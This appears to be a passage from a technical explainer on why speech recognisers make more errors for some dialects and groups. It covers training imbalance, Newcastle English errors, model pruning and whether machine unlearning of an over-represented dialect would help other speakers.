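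Despite these experiences, 75.5% of respondents said they would provide voice recordings to improve the systems, and another 18% said they might. One Atlanta participant, who had said recognition errors left them feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated," was willing to contribute but expected to be paid.

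## Why do recognisers make more errors for some groups?

The usual explanation is that recognisers learn mostly from speakers of mainstream varieties. This imbalance can produce a gap in error rates, and understanding how it does so helps identify when removing data might narrow that gap. Other causes, such as how transcripts are spelled and how models are shrunk to run with less computation, could remain even if every group supplied an equal share of the training speech.

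### How imbalance produces errors

Training adjusts a recogniser's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the training recordings. If group g supplies a share p_g of those recordings, the average loss is a weighted sum of the groups' own average losses:

L(θ) = Σ p_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the sum runs over the groups. Each training step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and the gradients combine with the same weights. If group A supplies 90% of the data and group B 10%,

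∇L = 0.9 ∇L_A + 0.1 ∇L_B

The effect depends on whether the two groups need the same parameters. Suppose group A uses a vowel in "see" that group B uses in "say". The vowel is equally common in both groups' speech, and nothing else in the recording reveals the accent or the intended word. If the recogniser gives "see" probability q and "say" probability 1 − q, the average loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

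If training starts at q = 0.5, each group A recording initially raises the recogniser's score for "see" by as much as each group B recording lowers it. Group A has nine times as many recordings, so q rises until it settles at 0.9. There, the recogniser's error is nine times as large on a group B recording as on a group A recording, so each group B recording changes the score nine times as much and the two groups' effects cancel out. A recogniser that outputs the more probable word will now write "see" every time, making no errors on this vowel for group A and getting it wrong every time for group B.

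If both groups supplied equal shares of the training data, the probability would settle at 0.5 and the recogniser would still have to guess. To resolve the conflict, it needs to infer the accent from the rest of the utterance and interpret the vowel accordingly. An encoder can learn to do this because its representations reflect neighbouring sounds. But the parameters that serve only group B receive a tenth of the training signal, so the model tends to learn them slowly and from few examples.

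Where the two groups pronounce a word alike, their recordings produce gradients that point the same way, so training on group A's recordings also improves recognition for group B. The split of training data between the groups then matters much less. Two dialects of one language probably share much of what a recogniser has to learn.

### Tracing errors to a local dialect

The example of "say" and "see" comes from Newcastle. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, ran interviews with 83 local speakers through Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, using its UK English setting. Rev AI had done best of the four systems that Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, tried on recordings from the same collection, but its WER was still about 32%. Two phoneticians listened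 to the audio and linked 3,005 errors to features of the dialect. These are some of them:

| Newcastle feature | Speaker's words | Rev AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Say" and "fail" with little or no glide in the vowel | say, failed | see, field |
| Several local vowels in words such as "like" | like, mind, bikes | lake, mean, backs |
| The same vowel in "foot" and "strut" | son, gun | soon, good |
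| "P", "t" or "k" partly replaced by a catch in the throat | bottom, skipping | bump, skiing |
| "Me" for "my" | me own, me night | New Orleans, midnight |
| "Gan" for "go" | gan | gun, gone, can |

Pronunciation accounted for 61% of the dialect errors and vocabulary, including place names, for 20%. "Aye", the local word for "yes", caused more than a third of the errors on local vocabulary. Another 8% involved grammar, and in 10% Rev AI replaced a dialect form with a standard one without changing the meaning. The phoneticians left out errors due to noise or overlapping speech and any that they could not confidently tie to a local feature.

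To check the attributions against the audio, Serditova and Tang measured the vowels of words like "say" and "coat" in 12 speakers with few, some or many errors on those vowels. A woman with one such error had clear glides, close to those of mainstream English. Two speakers with 15 and 12 errors had glides that moved towards the centre of the mouth, as in local pronunciations. Error counts matched the glides less closely elsewhere, as two women with broadly similar glides had one and five errors. The comparison covers selected speakers and includes no statistical test, so it supports a link between pronunciation and errors but does not measure its strength.

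Men's speech accounted for 57% of all errors, but the only statistically significant gender difference was in vocabulary. "Nowt" (nothing) and "canny" (good) were among the words that caused more errors in men's speech, which fits the idea that some gender gaps reflect differences in how much dialect men and women use.

The weighted loss would lead to vowel errors like these if the dialect made up a small share of the training data. We can't confirm that it did, because Rev AI keeps its training data secret.

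### Evidence on the mix of training speakers

For *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French radio and television. Women made up 33% of the speakers in these recordings and had 23% of the speaking time. On another 70 hours of broadcasts, the average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

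The gap came from people who spoke only briefly, among whom the average WER was 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men, and from spontaneous speech, where it was 61.3% for women and 46.5% for men. Among anchors, who spoke often and at length, the median WER was 21% for both, and in prepared speech, such as news reports, it was 18% for women and 21% for men. All the training speech was prepared, so a woman reading the news differed from most of it only in her voice, while a woman in a debate also differed in her manner of speaking.

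Garnerin and colleagues suggest that speaker adaptation, which adjusts the recogniser to each voice using that person's own speech, compensated for the shortage of women when a speaker talked for long enough. They did not test this by switching adaptation off. The programmes also differed in many ways besides their speakers' gender, and women had a lower WER than men on some of them.

Experiments that change each group's share of the training data show that imbalance is only part of the explanation. In a 2021 study by Garnerin's group, cited by Serditova and Tang, women had higher WERs than men even when the training data contained substantially more female than male speech. A recogniser for Irish also performed unequally across dialects after researchers had balanced its training data.

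The number of speakers in the training data can matter more than the hours of speech. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a multilingual model on small amounts of English, Spanish or Mandarin and tested it on accents absent from the fine-tuning data, using the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. For English, most experiments used only American speakers for fine-tuning, and the test speakers' first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese.

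With five hours of American training speech in total, increasing the number of speakers from 5 to 15 lowered the character error rate (CER) from 17.3% to 15.7%. With two and a half hours of Mandarin, the same increase lowered it from 60.3% to 39.9%. By contrast, increasing the recordings of a single American speaker from 5 hours to 40 improved recognition of familiar accents but left the CER on unfamiliar ones at about 20%.

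Adding accents to the training data made little difference. Yong and colleagues took 20 American speakers with an hour of speech each and replaced up to four of them with speakers from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The character error rate on second-language accents fell only from 17.3% to 16.8%, and in the equivalent Mandarin experiment it rose by about one percentage point. None of the added speakers had any of the test accents, so the result does not show whether training on a badly served group's own speech would help. It suggests that a variety of voices within one accent improves recognition of other accents. An over-represented dialect may supply much of that variety.

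Outside researchers often don't know how much of a large recogniser's training speech came from each accent. Mojarad and Tang, for example, describe Whisper's training data by its size and origin, which does not reveal the accent shares. Public collections are more informative, but only about speakers whose details were recorded. Yong and colleagues report that nearly 70% of the accent-labelled training speech in the English part of Common Voice is US English and about 25% is English from England. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 66 open speech collections, more than a third of which lacked information on speakers' gender. Without such records, it is hard to tell which dialect is over-represented or to find the recordings whose influence an engineer might want to remove.

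### Dialect grammar

A decoder trained to predict standard English may turn "she happy" into "she's happy", even if the recording contains no "is". African American English (AAE) is very rare in the text used for this training. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. Common quality filters also remove AAE more often than mainstream American English.

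Their own results fit this explanation but do not confirm it. For all five recognisers, the WER of an utterance was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher when the speaker omitted "is" or "are" than when the speaker included the word. Reducing a final consonant made the word harder to recognise but added at most 3.2 points to the WER of the utterance.

Two of the five recognisers, both versions of wav2vec 2.0, ran without a separate language model. Their penalties for the omitted verb were 11.1 and 13.0 points, about as large as the others'. A network that outputs letters can still learn something about wording from its training transcripts, so override remains possible. Establishing override would require checking each recogniser's output where the verb was missing, which Mojarad and Tang did not do. They also did not account for other dialect features in the same utterances, and these may explain part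 of the penalty.

The Newcastle transcripts contain clearer examples of standard grammar replacing a speaker's own. Rev AI turned "haven't give" into "haven't given" and "me life" into "my life". The language model may not be responsible even for these changes. If the transcribers of the training recordings corrected speakers' grammar, the recogniser could have learned to do the same.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found no sign that recognisers built on large language models widen ethnic gaps in general, although they might be expected to. Among the more accurate models, Granite-Speech-8B, which uses a large language model as its decoder, had the lowest ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's WER to the best-served group's, at 2.28. The three Whisper models had ratios between 3.13 and 4.04. But these ratios come from Fair-Speech, which does not test dialect grammar.

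### Transcripts, tokens and recording conditions

Transcription conventions also contribute to the measured gap. Mojarad and Tang informally examined the output of wav2vec 2.0 and noticed that it often wrote "dat" for "that", as the speakers had pronounced it. The reference transcripts use standard spelling, so these faithful renderings count as errors, as they do in the phonetic tests by Saha and colleagues. The transcripts do follow the speaker's grammar, so a recogniser that inserts an "is" the speaker left out is also marked wrong. Rev AI produced some American spellings, such as "math" for "maths", despite its UK setting, but spelling accounted for only 21 of the 3,005 Newcastle errors.

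Many recognisers build their output from tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Developers usually compile the list by merging letter sequences that are frequent in a large body of text. Words from languages with little text therefore tend to split into more fragments, which gives the decoder more to get right. Lin and colleagues point out that more speech data cannot fix this, because the problem is in the list. The evidence they cite concerns whole languages. Dialect words such as Newcastle's "divn't" (don't) might be affected in the same way, but this would need to be tested separately.

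Recording conditions can vary with group too. According to Lin and colleagues, recordings of marginalised people more often come from cheap equipment or rooms with a strong echo. A model may then associate the sound of the equipment or room with the group, instead of learning features of speech that are reliable in any setting. Other effects arise after training, such as when the codecs that compress speech for telephone calls degrade women's voices more than men's.

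### Model compression

Developers often shrink a trained recogniser so that it costs less to run. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* examined pruning, which in this case meant deleting whole layers of the encoder. The researchers connected the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v2 to a language model through a small adapter network. They deleted the top encoder layers two at a time, and after each deletion they trained a new adapter on 100 hours of English from Common Voice. The WERs on Fair-Speech, in per cent, were:

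| Layers deleted | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian speakers | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| White speakers | 20.6 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Black speakers | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| All speakers | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| Black–Asian gap (points) | 13.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 24.5 |

Deleting two layers slightly lowered the overall WER but raised it for Black speakers. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have preferred the pruned model. Deleting eight layers nearly doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers in percentage points, although the ratio of their WERs fell from 1.99 to 1.92 because both had become high.

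The researchers then used LoRA to train a small set of extra parameters inside the language model. With eight layers deleted, this lowered the overall WER from 37.6% to 33.0%, but the ratio rose to 2.22 because LoRA helped the better-served group more.

The 0.9-point rise for Black speakers after the first deletion could be chance, because it comes from a single training run and the significance test resampled utterances instead of speakers. The steady growth of the gap over eight layers is less likely to be chance, but it may not apply to other systems or test sets. Even before pruning, the combined system had a WER of 21.6% on Fair-Speech, compared with 7.8% for the released Whisper-large-v3. On Common Voice, the WER gap between speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents and US speakers grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio stayed near 1.4. Lin and colleagues also cite a study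 of self-supervised speech models in which some forms of pruning reduced bias.

The weighted loss suggests one reason pruning might hurt the worst-served group most. A network with fewer layers has less capacity to interpret the same sound differently for different accents, so more sounds create conflicts like the one between "see" and "say". Training the adapter mostly on mainstream speech would then favour the majority's interpretation of those sounds. The pruning study did not test this explanation.

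### Which causes could removing data affect?

Removing the influence of some training data can help a group only if that influence was making its recognition worse. By that standard, the causes divide as follows:

| Cause | Could removing training data help? |
|---|---|
| Dialects use the same sound or word differently | Yes, if the removed recordings contain the dominant usage |
| Too few speakers or examples from a group | No, because removal adds none and may take away useful variety |
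| The decoder favours standard grammar | Partly, but some of the preference may come from written text |
| Training transcripts "correct" dialect | Yes, if someone can identify those transcripts |
| Poor recordings coincide with a group in training | Possibly, if the model has learned to associate the two |
| Noise, microphones and codecs during use | No |
| Token list | No, because developers fix it before training |
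| Test transcripts "correct" dialect | No, because they affect only the score |
| Compression | Not directly, because the damage occurs after training |

Even when two dialects conflict directly, removing recordings changes the recogniser's output only under certain conditions. In the "see" and "say" example, an engineer would have to remove more than 80 of every 90 recordings from group A before "say" became the more probable word, and the recogniser would then make all the errors on group A's speech.

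Removing group A recordings is more likely to help if the rest of the utterance gives some clue to the accent. Suppose the clues in one recording favour group B by four to one. With nine times as much training data from group A, a recogniser that weighs both correctly still favours "see", by nine to four. Removing 60 of every 90 group A recordings cuts the ratio of training data to three to one, and the recogniser then favours "say" by four to three. It makes fewer errors on group B utterances like this one, but more on the smaller share of group A utterances that give the same misleading clues. The total number of errors on this vowel falls if the two groups use the system equally, but rises if group A makes up 90% of users, as it did of the original training data.

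## What would it mean for a recogniser to unlearn a dialect?

Deleting recordings from a company's files does not change a recogniser that has already learned from them. The company could train a new recogniser on the remaining recordings, but this is expensive for a large model, and each later deletion request would require another training run. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust the existing recogniser's parameters. Much of the research responds to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still debated whether this right extends to trained models.

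### The definition and the objective

Unlearning starts by dividing the training data D into a forget set D_f, whose influence the engineer wants to remove, and a retain set D_r, which contains everything else. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, define three models:

θ_full ~ A(D)

θ_retr ~ A(D_r)

θ_unl ~ U(θ_full, D_f, D_r)

A is the training procedure, U is the unlearning method, and each θ is a set of parameters. Training on all the data produces the original model, θ_full, training on the retain set alone produces the retrained reference, θ_retr, and modifying the original produces the unlearned model, θ_unl. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", since chance factors in training, such as the order of the recordings, can produce different models from the same data. Ideally, unlearning would produce each possible model with the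 same probability as retraining. In practice, researchers usually check only whether the unlearned model's outputs resemble those of a retrained one.

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, write several common methods as a single objective. The method looks for parameters that minimise

L_f(D_f) + λL_r(D_r)

The forgetting loss L_f falls as the model forgets, the retaining loss L_r falls as the model improves on the retain set, and λ sets the weight given to retention. Both losses build on the ordinary training loss.

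Suppose a recogniser is trained on recordings of the vowel that group A uses in "see" and group B uses in "say". With 90 recordings from group A and 10 from group B, it gives "see" a probability of 0.9. If an engineer puts 60 of group A's recordings in the forget set, 30 of the remaining 40 contain "see", so retraining would give a probability of 0.75. A perfect unlearning method would lower the probability to exactly 0.75.

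### How five algorithms change the parameters

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, changing the parameters to raise the loss instead of lowering it:

θ ← θ + η∇L(D_f)

where η is the step size. In the combined objective, L_f is the training loss with a minus sign and λ is zero. The loss has no upper limit, so the process continues until the engineer stops it. In the vowel example, the probability of "see" falls past 0.75 and keeps falling towards zero. Once it drops below 0.5, the recogniser writes "say" for everyone, including the group A speakers whose recordings the engineer meant to keep. In a full-sized network, the same updates also alter parameters that recognise sounds common to both dialects.

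Random labelling fine-tunes the model on the forget set with wrong labels and on the retain set with correct ones. For a recogniser, a wrong label could be the transcript of another recording. If all 60 forgotten recordings are labelled "say" and every recording counts equally, the probability of "see" settles at 0.3. If the labels come from the whole vocabulary, about 60% of the probability goes to unrelated words. In both cases the recogniser learns new errors, which is different from never having been trained on the recordings.

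SalUn, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced for image models, limits random labelling to some of the parameters. It first computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and selects the parameters with the largest gradients, typically the top half. Only those parameters then change:

θ_unl = θ_full + m ⊙ Δθ

The mask m is 1 for each selected parameter and 0 for the rest, Δθ is the change that training makes, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A parameter with a large gradient strongly affects the forget set, but it may affect recognition of other speakers just as much. If two dialects share most of their sounds, many of the selected parameters probably serve both.

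SCRUB, by Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, and trains a second copy, called the student. It measures the distance d between their output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The student minimises

α × (average d on D_r) + β × (average training loss on D_r) − (average d on D_f)

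Because of the minus sign, training increases the difference between the student and the teacher on the forget set. This conflicts with the other terms, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set, which increase the difference, and passes over the retain set, which repair the damage to the student's performance. In the vowel example, the training loss pulls the probability towards 0.75, agreement with the teacher on retained recordings pulls it back towards 0.9, and the forgetting term pushes it away from 0.9. The result depends on how the terms are weighted and when training stops.

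The last method, from *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* by Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, uses two teachers. The student imitates the original model on retained examples and an "incompetent" teacher with random parameters on forgotten ones. If the incompetent teacher gives "see" and "say" equal probability and all 100 recordings count equally, the student's probability of "see" settles at (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.66. This happens to be near 0.75, but the original's 0.9 came partly from the forgotten recordings, so imitating it on retained recordings preserves some of the influence that the method should remove.

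The example has only one adjustable number, so no method can treat forgotten and retained recordings differently, as a full network can. Even in a full network, the size of the forget set matters. Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images from an image classifier. Retraining took 43 minutes and SalUn took less than 3, and the two resulting models differed by an average of 1.15 percentage points on four measures of accuracy and privacy. When they removed 50%, SalUn's average difference rose to 2.65 points, and most other methods also produced models that differed more from the retrained one. Unlearning an over-represented dialect could require removing at least half of the training data.

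A retrained model may also learn something the original never did. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a small network and artificial data containing two clues to the right answer. The simple clue is reliable everywhere, while the complex clue is reliable in the retain set but indicates the wrong answer in the forget set. The examples are scaled so that the complex clue's effects in the two sets cancel, and the original model therefore relies on the simple clue. Retraining without the forget set, however small that set is, makes the complex clue dominant. Random labelling does not reproduce this change, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. Gradient ascent eventually does, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

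Similarly, a recogniser trained on less of the dominant dialect might learn cues to other accents that the original ignored, and a method that only weakens old responses would not add those cues. Missing features can also affect later training. After removing 20% of an image model's training data, Dolgova and colleagues froze the model and trained a new output layer to classify flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model, 80.4% after SalUn and 75.5% after random labelling. An engineer who unlearns part of a dominant dialect before fine-tuning on other dialects might therefore start from a worse model.

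### What Cheng and Amiri proposed

In June 2025, Cheng and Amiri suggested "accent unlearning" as a direction for future research. They asked whether a recogniser could unlearn specific accents and still recognise speech, and argued that this would "prevent overfitting to dominant accents". They also listed, as a possible application, removing the biases that make recognition more accurate for one demographic group than another. They tested neither idea; their experiments covered keyword spotting and speaker identification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of transcribing sentences.

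Cheng and Amiri did not specify which recordings an engineer should forget, how many, or what error rates would count as success. "Overfitting" is also ambiguous here. It normally means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. A recogniser that works well for new speakers of the dominant dialect is not overfitted to that dialect in this sense, even if it works badly for everyone else. The proposal could mean any of the following:

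| What the engineer removes | What success would look like | Likely effect on speakers of the over-represented dialect |
|---|---|---|
| The influence of some of the dialect's recordings | The recogniser behaves as if retrained without them | A small rise in WER if enough similar speech remains |
| The ability to recognise the dialect | Transcripts of the dialect become useless | They can no longer use the system |
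| Accent information in the representations | A classifier cannot identify the accent, and WER does not rise | Little harm if the recogniser defaults to their pronunciation |
| A learned preference for the dialect's forms | The recogniser writes what speakers of each dialect actually said | Little change in clear speech, perhaps more errors in unclear speech |

Removing the influence of some recordings fits the formal definition of unlearning best. It need not make the dialect unrecognisable. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to forget Boeing aircraft but should still label most of them as aeroplanes, because it has learned from other aircraft. How well a network classifies what it has forgotten depends on what remains in the training data. In their tests, a network retrained without pictures of babies still classified 82% of them as people, down from 93%,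 while one retrained without rockets classified only 3% of them as vehicles, down from 82%. Two dialects of one language probably have enough in common for the result to be closer to the first case, especially if the engineer keeps some recordings of the dominant dialect.

Removing the ability to recognise a dialect is a different goal, although researchers use the same word for it. In *Quantum-Inspired Audio Unlearning*, Pathak, Shreshtha and colleagues (2025) report "accent unlearning" in a network that identifies which of 13 accents a speaker has. They aimed to reduce the network's accuracy on the Spanish accent to about zero while keeping its accuracy on the others the same. This network does not transcribe speech, so even complete success would not show how many words a recogniser would get wrong after a similar change. Cheng and Amiri also propose forgetting a language or dialect so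 that companies can remove ones they don't support.

As a remedy for bias, however, destroying recognition of the dominant dialect would be levelling down, or narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off while nobody gains. In the 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, raising the white speakers' average WER from 19% to the Black speakers' 35% would have closed the gap without improving recognition for Black speakers.

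Removing accent information comes closest to "feature-level" unlearning, the category in which Cheng and Amiri place accent unlearning. In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define this as making a model perform as though it had never seen a particular feature, such as skin colour, in any training example. They present it as a way to reduce bias when the feature is irrelevant to the task. Accent, however, is relevant to recognising words. Without clues to the speaker's accent, the recogniser in the vowel example would write "see" every time. Erasing accent could therefore leave the over-represented group well served and make recognition worse for the other group. In *ACES* (2026), partly removing accent directions from a recogniser's representations slightly raised both the mean WER, from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the accent gap, from 21.3 to 21.7 points.

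Removing a recogniser's preference for one dialect's forms would target errors such as Rev AI's change of "haven't give" to "haven't given" in the Newcastle interviews. The recogniser would ideally keep both forms and write whichever one the speaker used. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes a formal version of this, in which unlearning replaces incorrect labels instead of deleting examples. If transcribers had "corrected" dialect grammar in the training data, the engineer could restore the speakers' words and compare the result with a model retrained on the restored transcripts. Speakers of the dominant dialect could still lose some accuracy when their speech is unclear, because a preference for "she's happy" helps when the "s" is hard to hear.

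This is probably the most attractive version of the proposal, but it is hard to define as an unlearning task. A preference for standard grammar, such as the "is" in "she's happy", can come from thousands of correctly transcribed recordings, or from the written text used to train a language model. No single example is at fault, and no one file contains the preference. Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on particular pieces of training data and cannot target general patterns that a model has learned across many of them.

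### Why privacy and fairness need different tests

A person who asks a company to delete their recordings wants those particular recordings to stop influencing the model. One common test of whether this has happened is a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. After successful unlearning, the attack should do no better on forgotten examples than on examples the model was never trained on.

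*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines success as the recogniser handling a forgotten speaker like any other new speaker, which doesn't require transcribing them badly. The retrained reference had a word error rate (WER) of 11.05% on the forgotten speakers, whereas gradient ascent and SCRUB produced WERs above 99%. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) instead defines success as leaving all of an opted-out speaker's words out of the transcript. Someone may want that when another person records a meeting, but it would be a serious harm if a company applied it to everyone who spoke a certain dialect.

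Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right test of unlearning depends on its purpose. For privacy, they want the error on the forget set to be only as high as a retrained model's, because unusually high error can reveal that someone asked for deletion. If SCRUB raises the error too far, they go back to an earlier saved version of the model. For removing bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set. That makes sense when the forgotten labels are harmful, since the model should never predict them. But the transcripts of an over-represented dialect are mostly correct, so under this test a recogniser would score better the more errors it made on that dialect.

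A fairness claim concerns error rates for people who were never in the data. Someone whose dialect is rare in the training speech may have no recordings there to delete, but they still need the recogniser to transcribe their speech accurately. A model could pass every deletion test and still transcribe their speech as badly as before. A developer could also narrow the gap in error rates by adding recordings from their community, without removing anyone's data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites research on how fairness changes when deletion requests come disproportionately from a minority or majority group. If many speakers of a rare dialect withdrew their recordings, honouring their requests could make the recogniser worse for others who speak it.

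Research on images shows that a forgetting score can be misleading. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label faces as young women, young men, old women or old men. They then suppressed the "young woman" label, which belonged to the largest and best-served group. In one version of CLIP, accuracy for young women fell from 99% to 0%, while accuracy for old women, the worst-served group, rose from about 26% to 97% because the model could no longer mislabel them as young women. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew from 73 to 97 points. Two of the three methods widened the gap in this way. The third narrowed it, but forgot only partially and lowered the average accuracy of the other groups from 55% to 33%. A speech recogniser chooses among words instead of group labels,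 so these figures do not predict what would happen to a dialect.

The choice of fairness measure matters too. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), another study of image models, found that unlearning often brought groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, but differences in their error rates persisted. For speech recognition, the relevant test compares WER before and after unlearning on new speakers of each dialect, including the over-represented one. The retrained reference needs the same test, because if retraining without part of the dominant dialect does not lower anyone else's WER, an unlearning method that reproduces retraining perfectly won't either.

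## Would forgetting an over-represented dialect help other speakers?

Testing whether forgetting a dominant dialect would help other speakers doesn't require unlearning. Perfect unlearning would only reproduce a recogniser retrained without the forgotten recordings, so an engineer can train one recogniser with 1,000 hours of the dominant dialect and another without them, then compare their word error rates on other speakers. An imperfect unlearning algorithm might still help some group by accident, but that benefit would come from the algorithm's errors, not from the forgetting.

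Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, usually for other reasons, and their designs differ from unlearning in ways that affect the answer. Unlearning only removes data, whereas many experiments keep the training set at a fixed size by replacing each recording removed from one group with a recording from another. The other group then has more of its own speech in the training set as well as less competing speech, which makes removal look more effective than it is. A company that unlearns part of a dialect also starts from a recogniser trained on all the data, so the result should be compared with that recogniser, even where a smaller balanced model is the better scientific control.

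### Why removal might help, and why it might not

When two dialects use the same sound for different words, the model tends to choose the larger dialect's word, because that dialect's recordings carry more total weight in the training loss. Removing some of them gives the other dialects more weight without requiring new speech data. It may also free capacity, because the larger dialect's rarer words and pronunciations occupy some of the network's limited parameters.

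Engineers who build image classifiers often discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, and more elaborate methods show no clear advantage. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation, using a classifier that places its boundary midway between the outermost training examples of two classes. Suppose both classes follow bell curves of the same width, with 10,000 examples of one and 100 of the other. On average, the most extreme example lies 3.85 standard deviations from the centre in the large class and 2.51 in the small one. The boundary therefore shifts towards the small class by half the difference, 0.67 standard deviations, and misclassifies more of that class. Discarding 9,900 examples of the large class brings the boundary back to the middle. If the classes have hard limits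 instead of tails, both samples reach almost to the limit, so discarding data barely moves the boundary.

This result may not apply to dialects. When Chaudhuri and colleagues extend it from classes to groups, the over-represented groups are combinations of a label and an attribute. In Waterbirds, a standard image test, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut, and discarding the common combinations removes it. Speakers of an over-represented dialect, however, say mostly the same words as everyone else, so the dialect alone gives little clue to the word, except for the sounds and forms on which dialects conflict.

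Removing recordings of the dominant dialect could also make recognition worse for speakers of other dialects. Those recordings contain consonants, common words and background noise that the recogniser must handle for all speakers, and each may add another voice to the training data. The net effect should depend on how much of the material conflicts with other dialects, how much they share, and how much data there was to begin with. If a recogniser has only 50 hours of training speech, losing even one hour matters. If it has several hundred thousand, removing the last ten thousand hours of the dominant dialect may do little harm. None of the training or fine-tuning sets in the experiments below exceeds 1,000 hours, so the results are most relevant to systems trained on relatively little speech.

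### A smaller gap can be a worse result

Suppose 90% of a recogniser's users belong to group A, with a WER of 10%, and 10% belong to group B, with a WER of 20%. Everyone speaks the same number of words. Compare two ways of changing the system:

| | Group A WER | Group B WER | Gap (points) | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10% | 20% | 10 | 11.0% |
| Group A gets worse | 15% | 20% | 5 | 15.5% |
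| Group B gets better | 10% | 17% | 7 | 10.7% |

Making recognition worse for group A halves the gap in error rates, whereas improving it for group B narrows the gap by less than a third. A developer who judged fairness by the gap alone would choose to make recognition worse for group A. But this levelling down does not help group B, and the recogniser makes 41% more errors overall. Only someone who values equal error rates for their own sake has a reason to prefer it.

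Real changes may fall in between. If a change raised group A's WER to 12% and cut group B's from 20% to 15%, the worst-served group would benefit, but overall WER would rise to 12.3%. Because group A has nine times as many users, each one-point rise in its WER requires a nine-point drop in group B's to keep the overall rate level. A developer might still accept the trade, because the drop to 15% could make the system usable for people who had given up on it. That argument depends on a real gain for group B, and the experiments show whether removal provides one.

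### Twelve Irish recognisers

The most direct test comes from Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*. Irish has no spoken standard, and its three main dialects are those of Ulster in the north, Connacht in the west and Munster in the south. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model, a version of wav2vec 2.0, on twelve training sets. The small balanced set had 16 hours of read speech from each dialect plus about 5 hours from non-native speakers. The large balanced set added 30 hours of spontaneous speech per dialect, mostly from broadcasts. They made other sets by removing one dialect from either balanced set, or by adding one dialect's 30 hours to the small set.

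All twelve recognisers transcribed the same 2.5 hours of speech from new speakers, balanced by dialect and gender. Lonergan and colleagues used no separate language model, because Irish text collections don't record dialect and might have favoured one. This made every WER higher than a finished product's would be. The WERs, in per cent, were:

| Training set | Hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster | Range (points) |
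|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced | 53.5 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 6.7 |
| Small balanced, cut to 11 hours per dialect | 37.5 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 5.6 |
| Small without Ulster | 37.9 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 19.7 |
| Small without Connacht | 36.7 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 5.8 |
| Small without Munster | 37.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 8.1 |
| Small plus 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 | 5.2 |
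| Small plus 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 8.6 |
| Small plus 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Large balanced | 143.5 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Large without Ulster | 97.9 | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Large without Connacht | 96.7 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| Large without Munster | 97.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 6.6 |

Balancing the hours of speech across dialects did not equalise accuracy. Ulster speakers had the highest WER with all three balanced sets and Munster speakers the lowest, though Munster's lead over Connacht almost vanished with the smallest set. Ulster plausibly did worst because Munster and Connacht, the two southern dialects, resemble each other, so each benefits from the other's recordings. If so, a corpus with equal hours still over-represents the south. This resemblance doesn't explain why Munster does better than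 Connacht, which lies between the other two dialects both geographically and in its behaviour in these tests.

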